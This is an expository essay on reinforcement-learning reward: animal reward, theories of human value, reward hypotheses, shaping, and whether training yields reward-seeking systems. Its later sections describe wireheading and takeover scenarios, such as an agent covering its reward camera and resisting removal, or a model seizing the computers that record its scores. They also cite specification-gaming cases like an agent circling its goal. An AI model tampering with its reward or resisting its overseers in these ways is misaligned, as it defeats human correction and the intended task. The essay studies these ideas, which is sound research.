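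Another difference is that engineers choose the rule for assigning reward in an AI system, whereas evolution shaped an animal's innate rewards. Barto describes computer experiments in which Singh and colleagues tested many reward functions on simulated agents. The agents learned from their own rewards, but the researchers judged each reward function by a separate measure of evolutionary fitness across several environments. Rewarding exploration and play as well as eating could make the agents fitter, because what they learned was useful later. This may be why monkeys will work for hours on a mechanical puzzle without getting any food for it. Engineers also choose a reward to serve a further goal, but they can revise it when it fails. An animal's innate rewards reflect the conditions in which its ancestors lived, even if those conditions have changed.

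Animals go on learning after an experimenter stops the rewards. The rats that found plain water where they expected sugar soon visited the port less often. A chatbot doesn't keep learning like this after its training ends, because no grader is scoring its answers and nothing is changing its weights. It is therefore usually wrong to say that a chatbot gets rewards while it talks to someone, unless its developers are still training it on those conversations.

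Sutton and Barto also acknowledge that their single scale doesn't match how animals handle good and bad outcomes. The brain systems for approaching attractive things use different mechanisms from those for avoiding harmful ones. In an algorithm, good and bad outcomes differ only in sign, and subtracting a baseline can reverse the sign. An unexpectedly mild penalty can therefore have the same effect as a reward, but only experiments can show whether a rat responds to an unexpectedly mild shock as it does to food. The effect of a dopamine burst also varies between species. When researchers used light to activate certain dopamine neurons in fruit flies, the flies learned avoidance, as they would from an electric shock.

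### What plays the part of the reward function in a person

In an AI training program, one can point to the code that computes the reward, but a person has no such code. De Font-Reaulx (2026) explains in *Evidentialism about Reward* why an equivalent is hard to find. Whatever plays the part of reward must update the person's predictions, so it has to be simple enough for innate brain signals to supply. It should also be what the person is ultimately trying to achieve. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that one number fills both roles, but in people, the things that fill one role often don't fill the other.

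One answer is that reward consists of innate signals, which things such as rich food, sex and bodily harm trigger without learning. This suits temporal-difference learning, which needs reward to be a stable number. De Font-Reaulx objects that if these signals are what people ultimately want, then science and love are only ways of getting more of them. The second objection is that the best possible life would then be one spent pressing a button that produced the signals, whereas people usually regard such behaviour as a disorder and can resist it when they think about it.

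In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes a version of the innate-signal view that partly avoids the charge about love and science. The example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan was born with a tendency to find companionship and displays of athletic skill rewarding, and he watched the Lions with his father and friends. Over time the team itself became a source of reward signals. Evolution supplied the basis for such attachments without specifying what people would become attached to. Someone can therefore care about a football team for its own sake.

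Sripada still holds that learning can't change the underlying reward function, because that function is the standard for whether learning succeeds or fails. A second reward function that selected the first would need a fixed standard of its own. Sripada concludes that an agent built this way isn't truly morally responsible for what it does, since it never had a chance to learn different basic aims. He says it is an open empirical question whether people are built this way.

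Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed where in the brain such a reward function might be. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, an online series that he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and the striatum, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and starts out with no knowledge. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares this subsystem to an untrained neural network. The "Steering Subsystem", centred on the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the reward signals. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes says that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this innate reward function.

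But people don't always want what their innate circuits reward. Byrnes distinguishes the innate reward function from a learned value function, which people use to judge plans. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of someone who refuses to try a highly addictive drug for fear of getting addicted. Their reward function would score taking the drug as good, but their learned values count against it, so they never take it and never get the reward. Some people with a drinking problem take disulfiram, which makes them feel ill if they drink. Byrnes describes this as almost editing one's own reward function to agree with one's values.

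In his account, people can also get a reward just by thinking. Someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment can get the reward then. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how this might work. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is somewhere in the room. If only the detector produced the penalty, a frightened person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would eventually learn that unseen spiders are harmless. He suggests that a learned predictor also feeds into the innate circuits, so that the thought of the spider triggers a penalty too.

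A reward of this kind depends on what happens inside the learner. Byrnes contrasts it with "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. Almost all reward functions used on language models are behaviorist in this sense, since the grader scores what a model writes or does. If Byrnes is right about human social drives, the grader in a person's brain can respond to the person's thoughts. That would be a larger difference from AI training than the choice of what to reward. But his division of the brain is a hypothesis, and a detailed story about spiders is not yet evidence that a particular circuit exists.

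Juechems and Summerfield think that innate signals can't explain enough of human behaviour. They start from what they call the "reward paradox". A game awards points for a good move, but an animal that eats an apple gets no points. It has only the taste of the apple and must work out its value. Innate mechanisms clearly do some of this valuing for hunger and fatigue, but it's harder to see how they could explain why a hamburger loses its appeal to someone nervous about an exam, or has none for a committed vegetarian.

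They suggest that people learn goals that work like the settings of a thermostat. A person has a current state and a desired state for hunger and thirst, and also for financial security and moral worth. Reward is a reduction in the distance between the current and desired states. Suppose someone is 4 units short of food and 3 short of water. The straight-line distance from the desired state is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of food reduces it to √(3² + 3²) = 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while one unit of water reduces it to 4.47, a reward of 0.53. If the person were no longer hungry but still 3 units short of water, another unit of food would increase the distance from 3 to 3.16, which the same rule counts as a small penalty.

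People seem able to make almost anything rewarding by adopting it as a goal. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* describes goal-dependent outcomes as a third class of reward, alongside primary and secondary ones. People can assign value to an outcome they have never encountered, without first pairing it with food or money, and then learn from it. Doing so also involves the deeper brain circuits that respond to ordinary rewards.

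De Font-Reaulx objects that the goal-based view doesn't explain where the goals come from. If people learn new goals, some standard must already determine which goals are worth learning, but on this view the goals themselves were supposed to provide that standard. He adds that wanting to prove the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, plays a very different role in the mind from a response to calories. *On the origin of the reward function* explores pairing with earlier rewards and learning from other people as two other possible sources of what people find rewarding. These could explain how new rewards arise, though a defender of the innate-signal view would reply that both processes must start with something that already has value.

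De Font-Reaulx proposes giving the two jobs to two different things. Reward signals are innate and simple, but people aren't trying to obtain them. They are trying to obtain what he calls basic value, which they can't observe directly, and the signals are evidence of it. He compares this with sight. Light on the retina leads a person to see a cup as half a metre away, but the person sees the cup's distance, not the light. Reading that a doughnut contains 600 calories can reduce someone's desire for it before any further reward signal arrives.

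On this view, a signal produced by pressing a button would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who wanted basic value would have no reason to seek it. The mathematics of learning need not change much. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 2 and the signal is 1 half the time and 3 the rest. Temporal-difference learning can still settle on 2 because the errors cancel out, but it can't correct a signal that is consistently wrong in one direction. De Font-Reaulx's example is a person for whom basic value lies in healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar.

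One objection is that nobody has said what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx replies that it is whatever quantity regulates motivation in a mind, and that nothing outside the mind has to correspond to it. He imagines a man called Kurt who does everything for the sake of holiness. We can fully explain Kurt's behaviour even if holiness doesn't exist. The same difficulty arose in an earlier online discussion of the idea that reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values. David Lorell, who defends that idea, gives the example of disliking escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. If you discover that people have an innate aversion to ants in the mouth, your disgust is weaker evidence about whether you value the dish, just as learning that the sprinklers were on makes a wet pavement weaker evidence of rain. Lorell also asks what "real values" reward is supposed to be evidence of, but leaves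 the question open.

Addiction is harder for the proposal to explain. If people treated reward signals purely as evidence, those who knew exactly how a drug acts on the brain could discount the signal and avoid addiction, but such knowledge doesn't reliably protect them. De Font-Reaulx could answer that some optical illusions also persist after people know about them, but then the comparison with illusions no longer explains why people can resist. Byrnes's account explains both resistance and addiction more easily. Learned values can keep a person away from the drug, and if the person takes it anyway, the reward changes those values.

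De Font-Reaulx and Sripada both think that a person's ultimate standard stays fixed, but they disagree about whether the reward signal is that standard or only evidence about it. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that looking for values only in explicit representations of reward is incomplete, because some of what a person values lies in how their mind divides up the possibilities before comparing them.

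### Whether a training reward could be felt

Getting rewards would imply that a system feels pleasure only if the system could feel something and the reward affected it at a time when it could feel the effect. The effect would also have to be like that of pleasure in an animal. Making behaviour more frequent isn't enough, because Skinner's reinforcers did that by definition, whether or not the animal enjoyed them.

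In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues that the reinforcement learning agents of the time already had "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance". He points to parallels between how these programs learn and how brains learn from reward and punishment. His conclusion is easiest to accept for people who think that sentience has degrees and depends on a mind's abilities and complexity. But he thinks that even people who consider consciousness all or nothing should give some probability to such programs having experiences that matter morally.

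*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) argues that if such agents have moral weight, people will need a general theory of the agents' happiness to set ethical standards for how to treat them. The paper describes its own theory as "very preliminary".

Turing defined reward for machines without presupposing any feelings. Barto observes that the textbook theory never mentions a feeling of pleasantness. He concedes that this may leave out something important, but thinks a theory of optimisation can do without it. Calling a number a reward is therefore no evidence that a machine trained on it feels anything, though neither remark shows that the machine feels nothing.

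The arithmetic of training gives a stronger reason to doubt that the grader's number determines how a model feels. With GRPO, as the earlier example showed, the advantages are the same whether the grader gives 1 and 0 for right and wrong answers or −1 and −3. Two copies of a language model, trained with these two graders on the same prompts and with the same random choices, would therefore have the same weights after every update. If the grader's number determined how they felt, one copy would feel good and the other bad, even though nothing inside them differed.

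If pleasure depended on the advantage instead of the score, a model that got seven out of eight answers to a prompt right would feel as much displeasure as pleasure, because the advantages of the answers to any one prompt always add up to zero. A model that got all eight right would feel neither. This could be true, but it doesn't fit the idea that a well-trained model has had a happy life.

The parallel with brains is also weakest where Tomasik's argument depends on it. The best match between algorithms and brains concerns prediction errors and dopamine, but Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine is not responsible for the pleasure of rewards. A machine could therefore copy the dopamine system's way of learning perfectly and still lack whatever makes sugar pleasant to a rat. A recent theory, reported in AlphaGalileo's *Brain’s Reward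 System May Be About Energy, Not Pleasure, Study Finds*, holds that brains reinforce behaviour that makes the body use energy more efficiently. If that is right, reward in a language model lacks even the basic function it serves in animals, because the model has no body to regulate.

In ordinary language model training, the score usually comes after the answer is complete and goes only to the training program, which is another reason to doubt that the model feels the reward. A network trained by meta-reinforcement learning receives its latest reward as one of its inputs, so it is a better candidate for feeling reward than a chatbot is, though using a number as information doesn't amount to enjoying it.

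These objections count only against inferring a language model's experiences from its rewards. The model could still have experiences for some other reason, such as the way it processes text. With rats, researchers can watch for signs of pleasure such as lip-licking. A language model's statements that it enjoys a task are much weaker evidence, because it learned to write from the words of people who do feel pleasure.

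## Whether a reward function states a goal

The standard account of an agent's goals in reinforcement learning is the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook, proposed in 2004. It holds that "what we mean by goals and purposes" can always be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Philosophers disagree about whether reward is what people ultimately pursue. Reward in Sutton's hypothesis doesn't mean pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a 2023 discussion between Sutton and Haas, with the example of an athlete who puts up with painful training because the reward is achieving a later goal.

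*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the stronger claim that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To keep the kitchen clean, the robot would have to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, remember where things are, and encourage small children to make less mess. On this view, maximising a simple reward in a rich enough environment requires perception, memory, language and social skill.

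Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the dishes, the pets and the children. The designers could add penalties to prevent this, but then much of the intelligence would come from the people who thought of the penalties. This is a good objection to the idea that a simple reward will produce the hoped-for abilities. It doesn't count against the older hypothesis, which is only that some reward function, however complicated, fits each goal. Whether even that is true depends on what counts as a goal.

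### A task with no reward function

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can always express a task as a reward function for a learner that maximises its reward. They considered only *Markov* reward functions, the standard kind, in which each reward depends on the current step and not on anything earlier. They proved that some tasks can't be expressed this way.

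In one of their examples there are two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose Bob walks back and forth between room A and room B, and presses a red or a green button each time he enters. Alice doesn't mind which room gets red, as long as the other gets green. She can choose four payments, one for each button in each room. Bob's two acceptable habits then earn, per round trip:

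- red in A + green in B
- green in A + red in B

The two unacceptable habits earn:

- red in A + red in B
- green in A + green in B

Each pair of habits uses all four payments once, so both pairs have the same total. If the acceptable habits earn 10 each, the unacceptable ones must average 10, so at least one of them earns Bob at least as much as the habits Alice wanted. This is true for any choice of payments, with or without discounting.

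The difficulty disappears if the state includes the last button Bob pressed, because Alice can then give him a reward of 1 whenever he presses the other colour. Another of the paper's examples is less troubling because the task requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can affect that choice.

Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. In small environments, usually with four states and three actions, they drew random sets of acceptable policies and found that in nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets a reward could express. Random sets of policies aren't much like the tasks people care about, though, so these proportions are little help in estimating how often a real designer would run into the problem. A more practical result is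 that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them, so Alice needs to know which environment Bob will be working in.

### Utility and reward

Economists and philosophers have an older way of representing goals with numbers, called a *utility function*. It gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible results. If one outcome has a utility of 10 and another 0, a coin toss between them is as good as a guaranteed outcome with a utility of 5.

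John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences have a utility function exactly when they meet four conditions. *Completeness* means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. *Transitivity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. *Independence* means that if an apple is better than a banana, a coin toss between an apple and chocolate is better than a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. *Continuity* means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

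A utility function ranks whole outcomes, which for an agent are complete histories of what happened, whereas a reward function scores single steps. A utility function can describe someone's preferences without anyone calculating it, but a training program has to calculate the reward. Adding 2 to every utility never changes the ranking, but adding 2 to every reward in the earlier maze example made it best never to leave.

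One can always turn a utility function into rewards by making the reward at each step equal the change in the utility of the agent's history so far. If that utility goes from 0 to 3, then 2, then 7, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to the final utility of 7. But these rewards may depend on the agent's whole history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what else a goal must satisfy for a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, to be enough.

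Bowling and colleagues found that a goal must meet exactly one more condition to have a Markov reward function, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. If one possible future is better than another by 10 units, adding the same step before both must change the gap to 10γ, where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on the added step but not on the two futures. If γ is 0.9, the gap becomes 9. An earlier step can shrink a preference but never reverse it. Alice's task breaks this rule, because pressing red in room A makes green the better choice in room B, and pressing green makes red better. A goal that meets all five conditions has a Markov reward function, with a discount that may vary from step to step, and a goal that breaks any of them has none. Bowling and colleagues also published the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

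Some ordinary goals don't meet the conditions. For example, a delivery company might want to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its average emissions to 10 units a day or less.

| Plan | Parcels a day | Emissions a day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 14 |
| C | 10 | 6 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 15 | 8 |
| Coin toss between B and C | 30 | 10 |

The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But it prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure. A designer could subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of emissions, but that is generally a different goal.

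Risk aversion can also be hard to express as a reward. In another of the paper's examples, an agent first gets 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If it cares enough about a predictable total, it should choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the second step can't produce this behavior, but one that also depends on the first step can, just as Alice's reward worked once the state included the last button.

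Completeness is the condition that philosophers are most likely to dispute. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some people consider certain things incomparable, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Such things aren't equally good to them, because if they were, adding a penny to one should settle the choice, and it doesn't. Anyone who writes a reward function for a goal that involves both has to invent an exchange rate between them. *Three Dogmas* concludes that researchers should know what they give up by using rewards and stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not that they should abandon rewards.

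Alice's task and the cautious agent fail only because the reward function can take too little into account, and a designer can fix both by letting it take more into account. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) think this fix has limits, because agents built from neural networks construct their own description of the situation and may never include everything that matters. They propose adding a principle they call coherence and using complex numbers as rewards. Their proposal is for future agents and doesn't change the five conditions. The goals that a reward function can't express with any amount of memory are those with hard limits on averages or with values that don't trade off. For these, a designer who insists on a reward function has to settle for a slightly different goal.

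### Many rewards, one best policy

If one reward function expresses a goal, others do too. For example, doubling every reward doubles every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Other changes make the rewards look very different without changing which behaviour is best.

Such changes can help an agent learn. Abel and colleagues credit Jonathan Sorg with distinguishing between using reward to define the task and using it as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task. An agent rewarded only at the end of a large maze may wander for a very long time before it finds anything to learn from. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. The agent may then pursue these added rewards and neglect the task.

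Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ (phi), called its *potential*, which can be any rough estimate of how promising the state is. At every step, the training program adds

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

to the original reward. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the best policies stay the same. The theorem also has a converse: if the added rewards don't have this form, there are environments in which they change which policy is best.

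Suppose a task has three states (start, middle and goal), and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 at the middle and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | Added F | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Waiting at the middle | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |
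| Middle back to start | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |

The two steps to the goal originally gave rewards of 0 and 1, and now they give 0.9 and 0. The return is the same, since 0 + 0.9 × 1 and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 both equal 0.9. An agent that waits for one step at the middle gets a return of 0.81 in either version. Going to the middle and back to the start gives a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth.

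This works because each potential appears twice, once when the agent enters a state and once when it leaves, and the two cancel. Over the two steps to the goal, the added rewards come to

(γΦ(middle) − Φ(start)) + γ(γΦ(goal) − Φ(middle)) = γ²Φ(goal) − Φ(start)

With Φ at zero at the goal, all that remains is −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy.

A plain bonus lacks this protection. If the designer had added 0.9 for each arrival at the middle and deducted nothing for leaving, going straight to the goal would earn 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while walking back and forth between the start and the middle forever would earn 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. Much the same thing happened in 1998, when researchers rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to ride around the destination indefinitely.

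Reaching the goal now gives no reward, so someone who saw only the new rewards in the table might well conclude that the designer wanted the agent to reach the middle. A goal can be inferred only from how the whole function ranks policies in a given environment, not from the size of individual rewards. Adding F works like a hint about where to look. For a Q-learning agent, it has the same effect on learning as leaving the reward unchanged and raising the agent's initial estimate for every action in each state by that state's potential, Φ.

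Under the theorem, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even when the potentials are poorly chosen, but an agent with little time to learn may then never find that policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the original rewards, and that shifting all the potentials by a constant can increase that benefit.

### When the best reward differs from the designer's aim

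Limited time to learn also explains why designers may do better by rewarding something other than what they want. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested this in the evolutionary simulations described earlier, treating fitness as the designer's aim.

In one experiment, an agent spent 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by 1 for every step on which the agent wasn't hungry, and eating kept hunger away for one step. Drinking didn't raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent learned by Q-learning, and the researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst.

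Many reward functions led to higher fitness than the obvious choice, which rewards the agent for not being hungry and ignores thirst. Every function that beat the best one that ignored thirst included a penalty for thirst. The best function overall gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and 0.5 or 1 when it wasn't hungry. The size of the extra penalty for thirst, 0.04, mattered because agents with too strong an incentive to drink were hardly ever thirsty but didn't eat enough.

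In the other experiment, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one of the boxes was half open and −0.05 otherwise. This small difference led the agent to practise opening the boxes while they were empty, so it could already open them when the food appeared. Agents with the best reward based only on eating started learning to use the boxes only then.

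In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues also report that the fittest agents ran back and forth between the two boxes, while agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one. Running back and forth worked because an open box took ten steps on average to close, longer than the average trip to the other box.

The search included the reward function that copies fitness, so it isn't surprising that the best one did at least as well. It is more interesting how much the winners differed from the aim. Rewards for drinking or opening boxes helped because the agents had to learn within a lifetime. They would have added little if the agents had already known the best policy for getting food. The researchers chose the grids, the features and the range of rewards, so the experiments show that such an advantage can exist, but not how large it would be elsewhere.

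Singh and colleagues compare their search with evolution. Barto quotes two economists, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who asked why, if descendants are all that count in evolution, "people have utility for anything else". The simulations suggest an answer. Every agent needed water, so it helped to build a penalty for thirst into the reward function. The water was in a different corner for each agent, so each had to learn where it was. Similarly, we would expect evolution to make sweetness rewarding, but not a particular tree.

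The analogy is imperfect because Singh and colleagues found their rewards by testing every candidate on a list, which evolution can't do. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) models evolution more closely. In its simulation, agents that maintain their energy live longer and have more children, and each child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes. Positive rewards for food evolved without anyone searching for them.

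### Rewards that treat means as ends

In the first simulation, drinking was a means to eating, and the best reward function gave drinking a reward of its own. But *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an example in which even a small reward for a means leads to the worst possible result.

Their agent moves between three states. The ordinary state gives a reward of 0, and attempts to leave it rarely succeed. When one does, the agent reaches a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can go straight to the real goal, which gives a large reward, and then it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose an attempt to leave succeeds one time in a hundred and the goal gives a reward of 100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the most any policy can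 achieve.

If the designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 because it leads to something good, a full round earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. But the agent can earn 5 per step by staying on the stepping stone. The best policy under the mistaken reward is therefore to stay there forever, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the lowest possible average. Even a mistaken reward of 1 would have made staying the best policy.

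The shaping formula would have prevented this. Without a discount, the reward it adds is Φ(next) − Φ(now). This is zero when the agent stays in place, so the agent would still receive −1 for each step it stayed on the stepping stone.

The mistaken reward can also arise when an algorithm infers rewards from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A person comparing two short clips of an agent's behaviour is likely to prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. The usual algorithm assumes that people judge only what happens within the clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, and there is enough data, the algorithm learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward. With longer clips, it learns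 a mixture of value and reward.

A 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* appears to show this happening. The agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key, and the learned reward function gave credit for being on the way there. The trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits. In real treatment, patients first resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for increasingly longer periods. A system that got credit for each short success might never move on to the longer ones, especially since a cured patient would stop coming.

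The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example, and the therapist is hypothetical. Marklund and colleagues say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, and they leave a more general theorem for later. They say an environment is risky when the goal is hard to reach repeatedly but some means to it is easy to repeat. Singh's agents avoided this problem because the researchers tested each reward function against fitness and discarded those that made agents drink or open boxes too much, which a designer can't do without a way to measure the real aim.

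### What the reward function defines

None of this refutes the textbook view that a reward function defines the agent's goal. Within the theory, once the environment and the discount are fixed, the reward function determines the value of every policy, and "optimal" means only that a policy has the highest value. Singh and colleagues also accept this view, and begin by stating that reward functions "determine the problem the learning agent is trying to solve".

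Engineers choose reward functions to state a goal. Sutton and Barto advise them to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not their own ideas about how to achieve it. A program that learns chess should therefore be rewarded for winning, not for intermediate steps such as capturing pieces. If a program trained this way captures every piece it can but loses, its designers can say exactly what it did wrong.

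The critics rely on the same idea. Marklund and colleagues can call a policy the worst possible only because they have a true reward function to judge it by. Fitness in Singh's simulations is also a number that adds up over a lifetime, much like a return. The critics object to particular reward functions that fail to match an aim, but they express the aim itself in much the same form. The shaping theorem also fits this view, in which two reward functions that rank all policies alike express the same goal.

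The claims that go beyond the theory are about what designers intend and what agents try to do. A reward function defines a goal, but that goal may not be the one its designer had in mind, and the designer may have made them differ on purpose to make learning easier. The textbook also describes an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", a remark that *Three Dogmas* quotes. This reasonably describes the training algorithm, which keeps adjusting the policy towards higher returns. Whether the trained policy also tries to increase reward is an empirical question. A maths grader that gives 1 for each correct final answer defines the best model as the one that is right most often, and that definition would hold even if every model trained on it turned out to be pursuing something else.

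## Whether training on reward produces a system that wants reward

Many arguments about dangerous AI have relied on the assumption that a capable enough learner will try to increase its reward by any means, including ones unrelated to its task. The purest example of such a learner is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that contradict what it has observed. It weights the remaining programs by length, with each extra bit halving a program's weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could complete this calculation, but theorists use AIXI to study what perfect reward maximisation would involve.

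Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent of this general kind would probably interfere with its own reward. In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the camera reads. The agent can test which is correct by putting a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

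Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and the agent has 1,000 steps left. If the camera hypothesis is right, leaving the paper in place gains 0.4 per step, or about 400 in total. Testing it for one step loses at most 0.6, so the test is worthwhile even if the agent gives that hypothesis only a 1 per cent chance. Once the paper works, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from removing it, and Cohen and his co-authors thought this could be catastrophic for people.

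Covering the camera is a form of *wireheading*, which means taking control of or stimulating one's own reward signal instead of achieving what the signal is meant to measure. The word alludes to experiments like Olds and Milner's, which used electrodes in rats' brains.

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, applied the worry to systems more like today's. She imagined a company that trains a model on many kinds of task using people's ratings. Raters make mistakes, so a model that does whatever they reward will outscore one that is always honest. If such a model cared about reward, it might eventually get more by taking over the computers that record its scores than by pleasing people. Cotra thought a model with some other aim might also have reason to take control, so her warning does not depend entirely on the model wanting reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*,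 cites her for the idea of *reward-seekers*, models that come to care about whatever produces their reward instead of the intended task.

AIXI pursues reward by definition, because its formula includes a search for the most rewarding action. REINFORCE doesn't build such a search into the network it trains. The model Cotra describes would have to learn to pursue reward during training, and critics doubt that it would.

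### What an update strengthens

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, says that while writing his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, he believed that trained agents try to maximise reward. He rejected that belief in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. A person who would rather have the brain's response to pizza than the pizza would be a reward optimiser. Turner accepts that training could produce such a system, but sees no good reason to expect it by default.

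Turner's first premise is that an update strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to reward. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain. This might strengthen the thought that the shop is nearby, the expectation of a fun evening, and the habit of taking out a wallet at a till. None of these is about reward. If the person had instead gone for pizza to activate their reward circuitry, that thought would have become stronger too. Turner recognises this as a route to wireheading, but it starts with someone who already acts to get reward.

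In his original essay, Turner said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. A gradient update can build new computations as well as strengthen old ones. His revised claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. REINFORCE also strengthens everything in a high-scoring answer, including any remark a chatbot happens to make about its grader.

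Planners are a clear exception to the premise, since they do choose actions for the reward they predict. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, the method from which GRPO derives. A planner will press its own reward button if its predictions are accurate and cover the button. But if nothing in its experience connects the button with reward, it may not predict any reward from pressing it.

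A model-free method can also produce a network that keeps adapting after training, as in meta-reinforcement learning. Suppose a network with no inputs chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. REINFORCE trains it to choose left, and if someone swaps the levers after training, it will keep choosing left indefinitely. If the network instead receives its recent choices and rewards as inputs, and the levers often swap during training, it will behave differently. After training, with its weights fixed, it will switch to the right lever once the left one has given no reward a few times.

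REINFORCE doesn't plan, but it produced a network that follows the reward when it moves. So knowing that a training algorithm only strengthens past behaviour doesn't tell us what the trained network will do. The example doesn't show that the second network is a reward optimiser, though. Getting reward is the whole task, so the game can't show whether the network would prefer the reward to the task. A language model usually doesn't receive its scores, so it would also have to infer what earns reward from other evidence.

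### The robot and the button

Turner thinks the word "reward" makes the reward-maximiser view seem more natural than it is, because people associate the word with pleasure. He suggests calling the number a "cognition-updater", which describes only its effect on the learner. Skinner preferred "reinforcement" to "reward" for a similar reason.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button that updates its cognition whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens routines such as "if there is trash near the centre of view, grab it". The robot later learns that the button causes these updates. It could now press the button itself, which would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner sees no reason why it would want to, because training has strengthened its interest in trash and not any interest in having its cognition updated.

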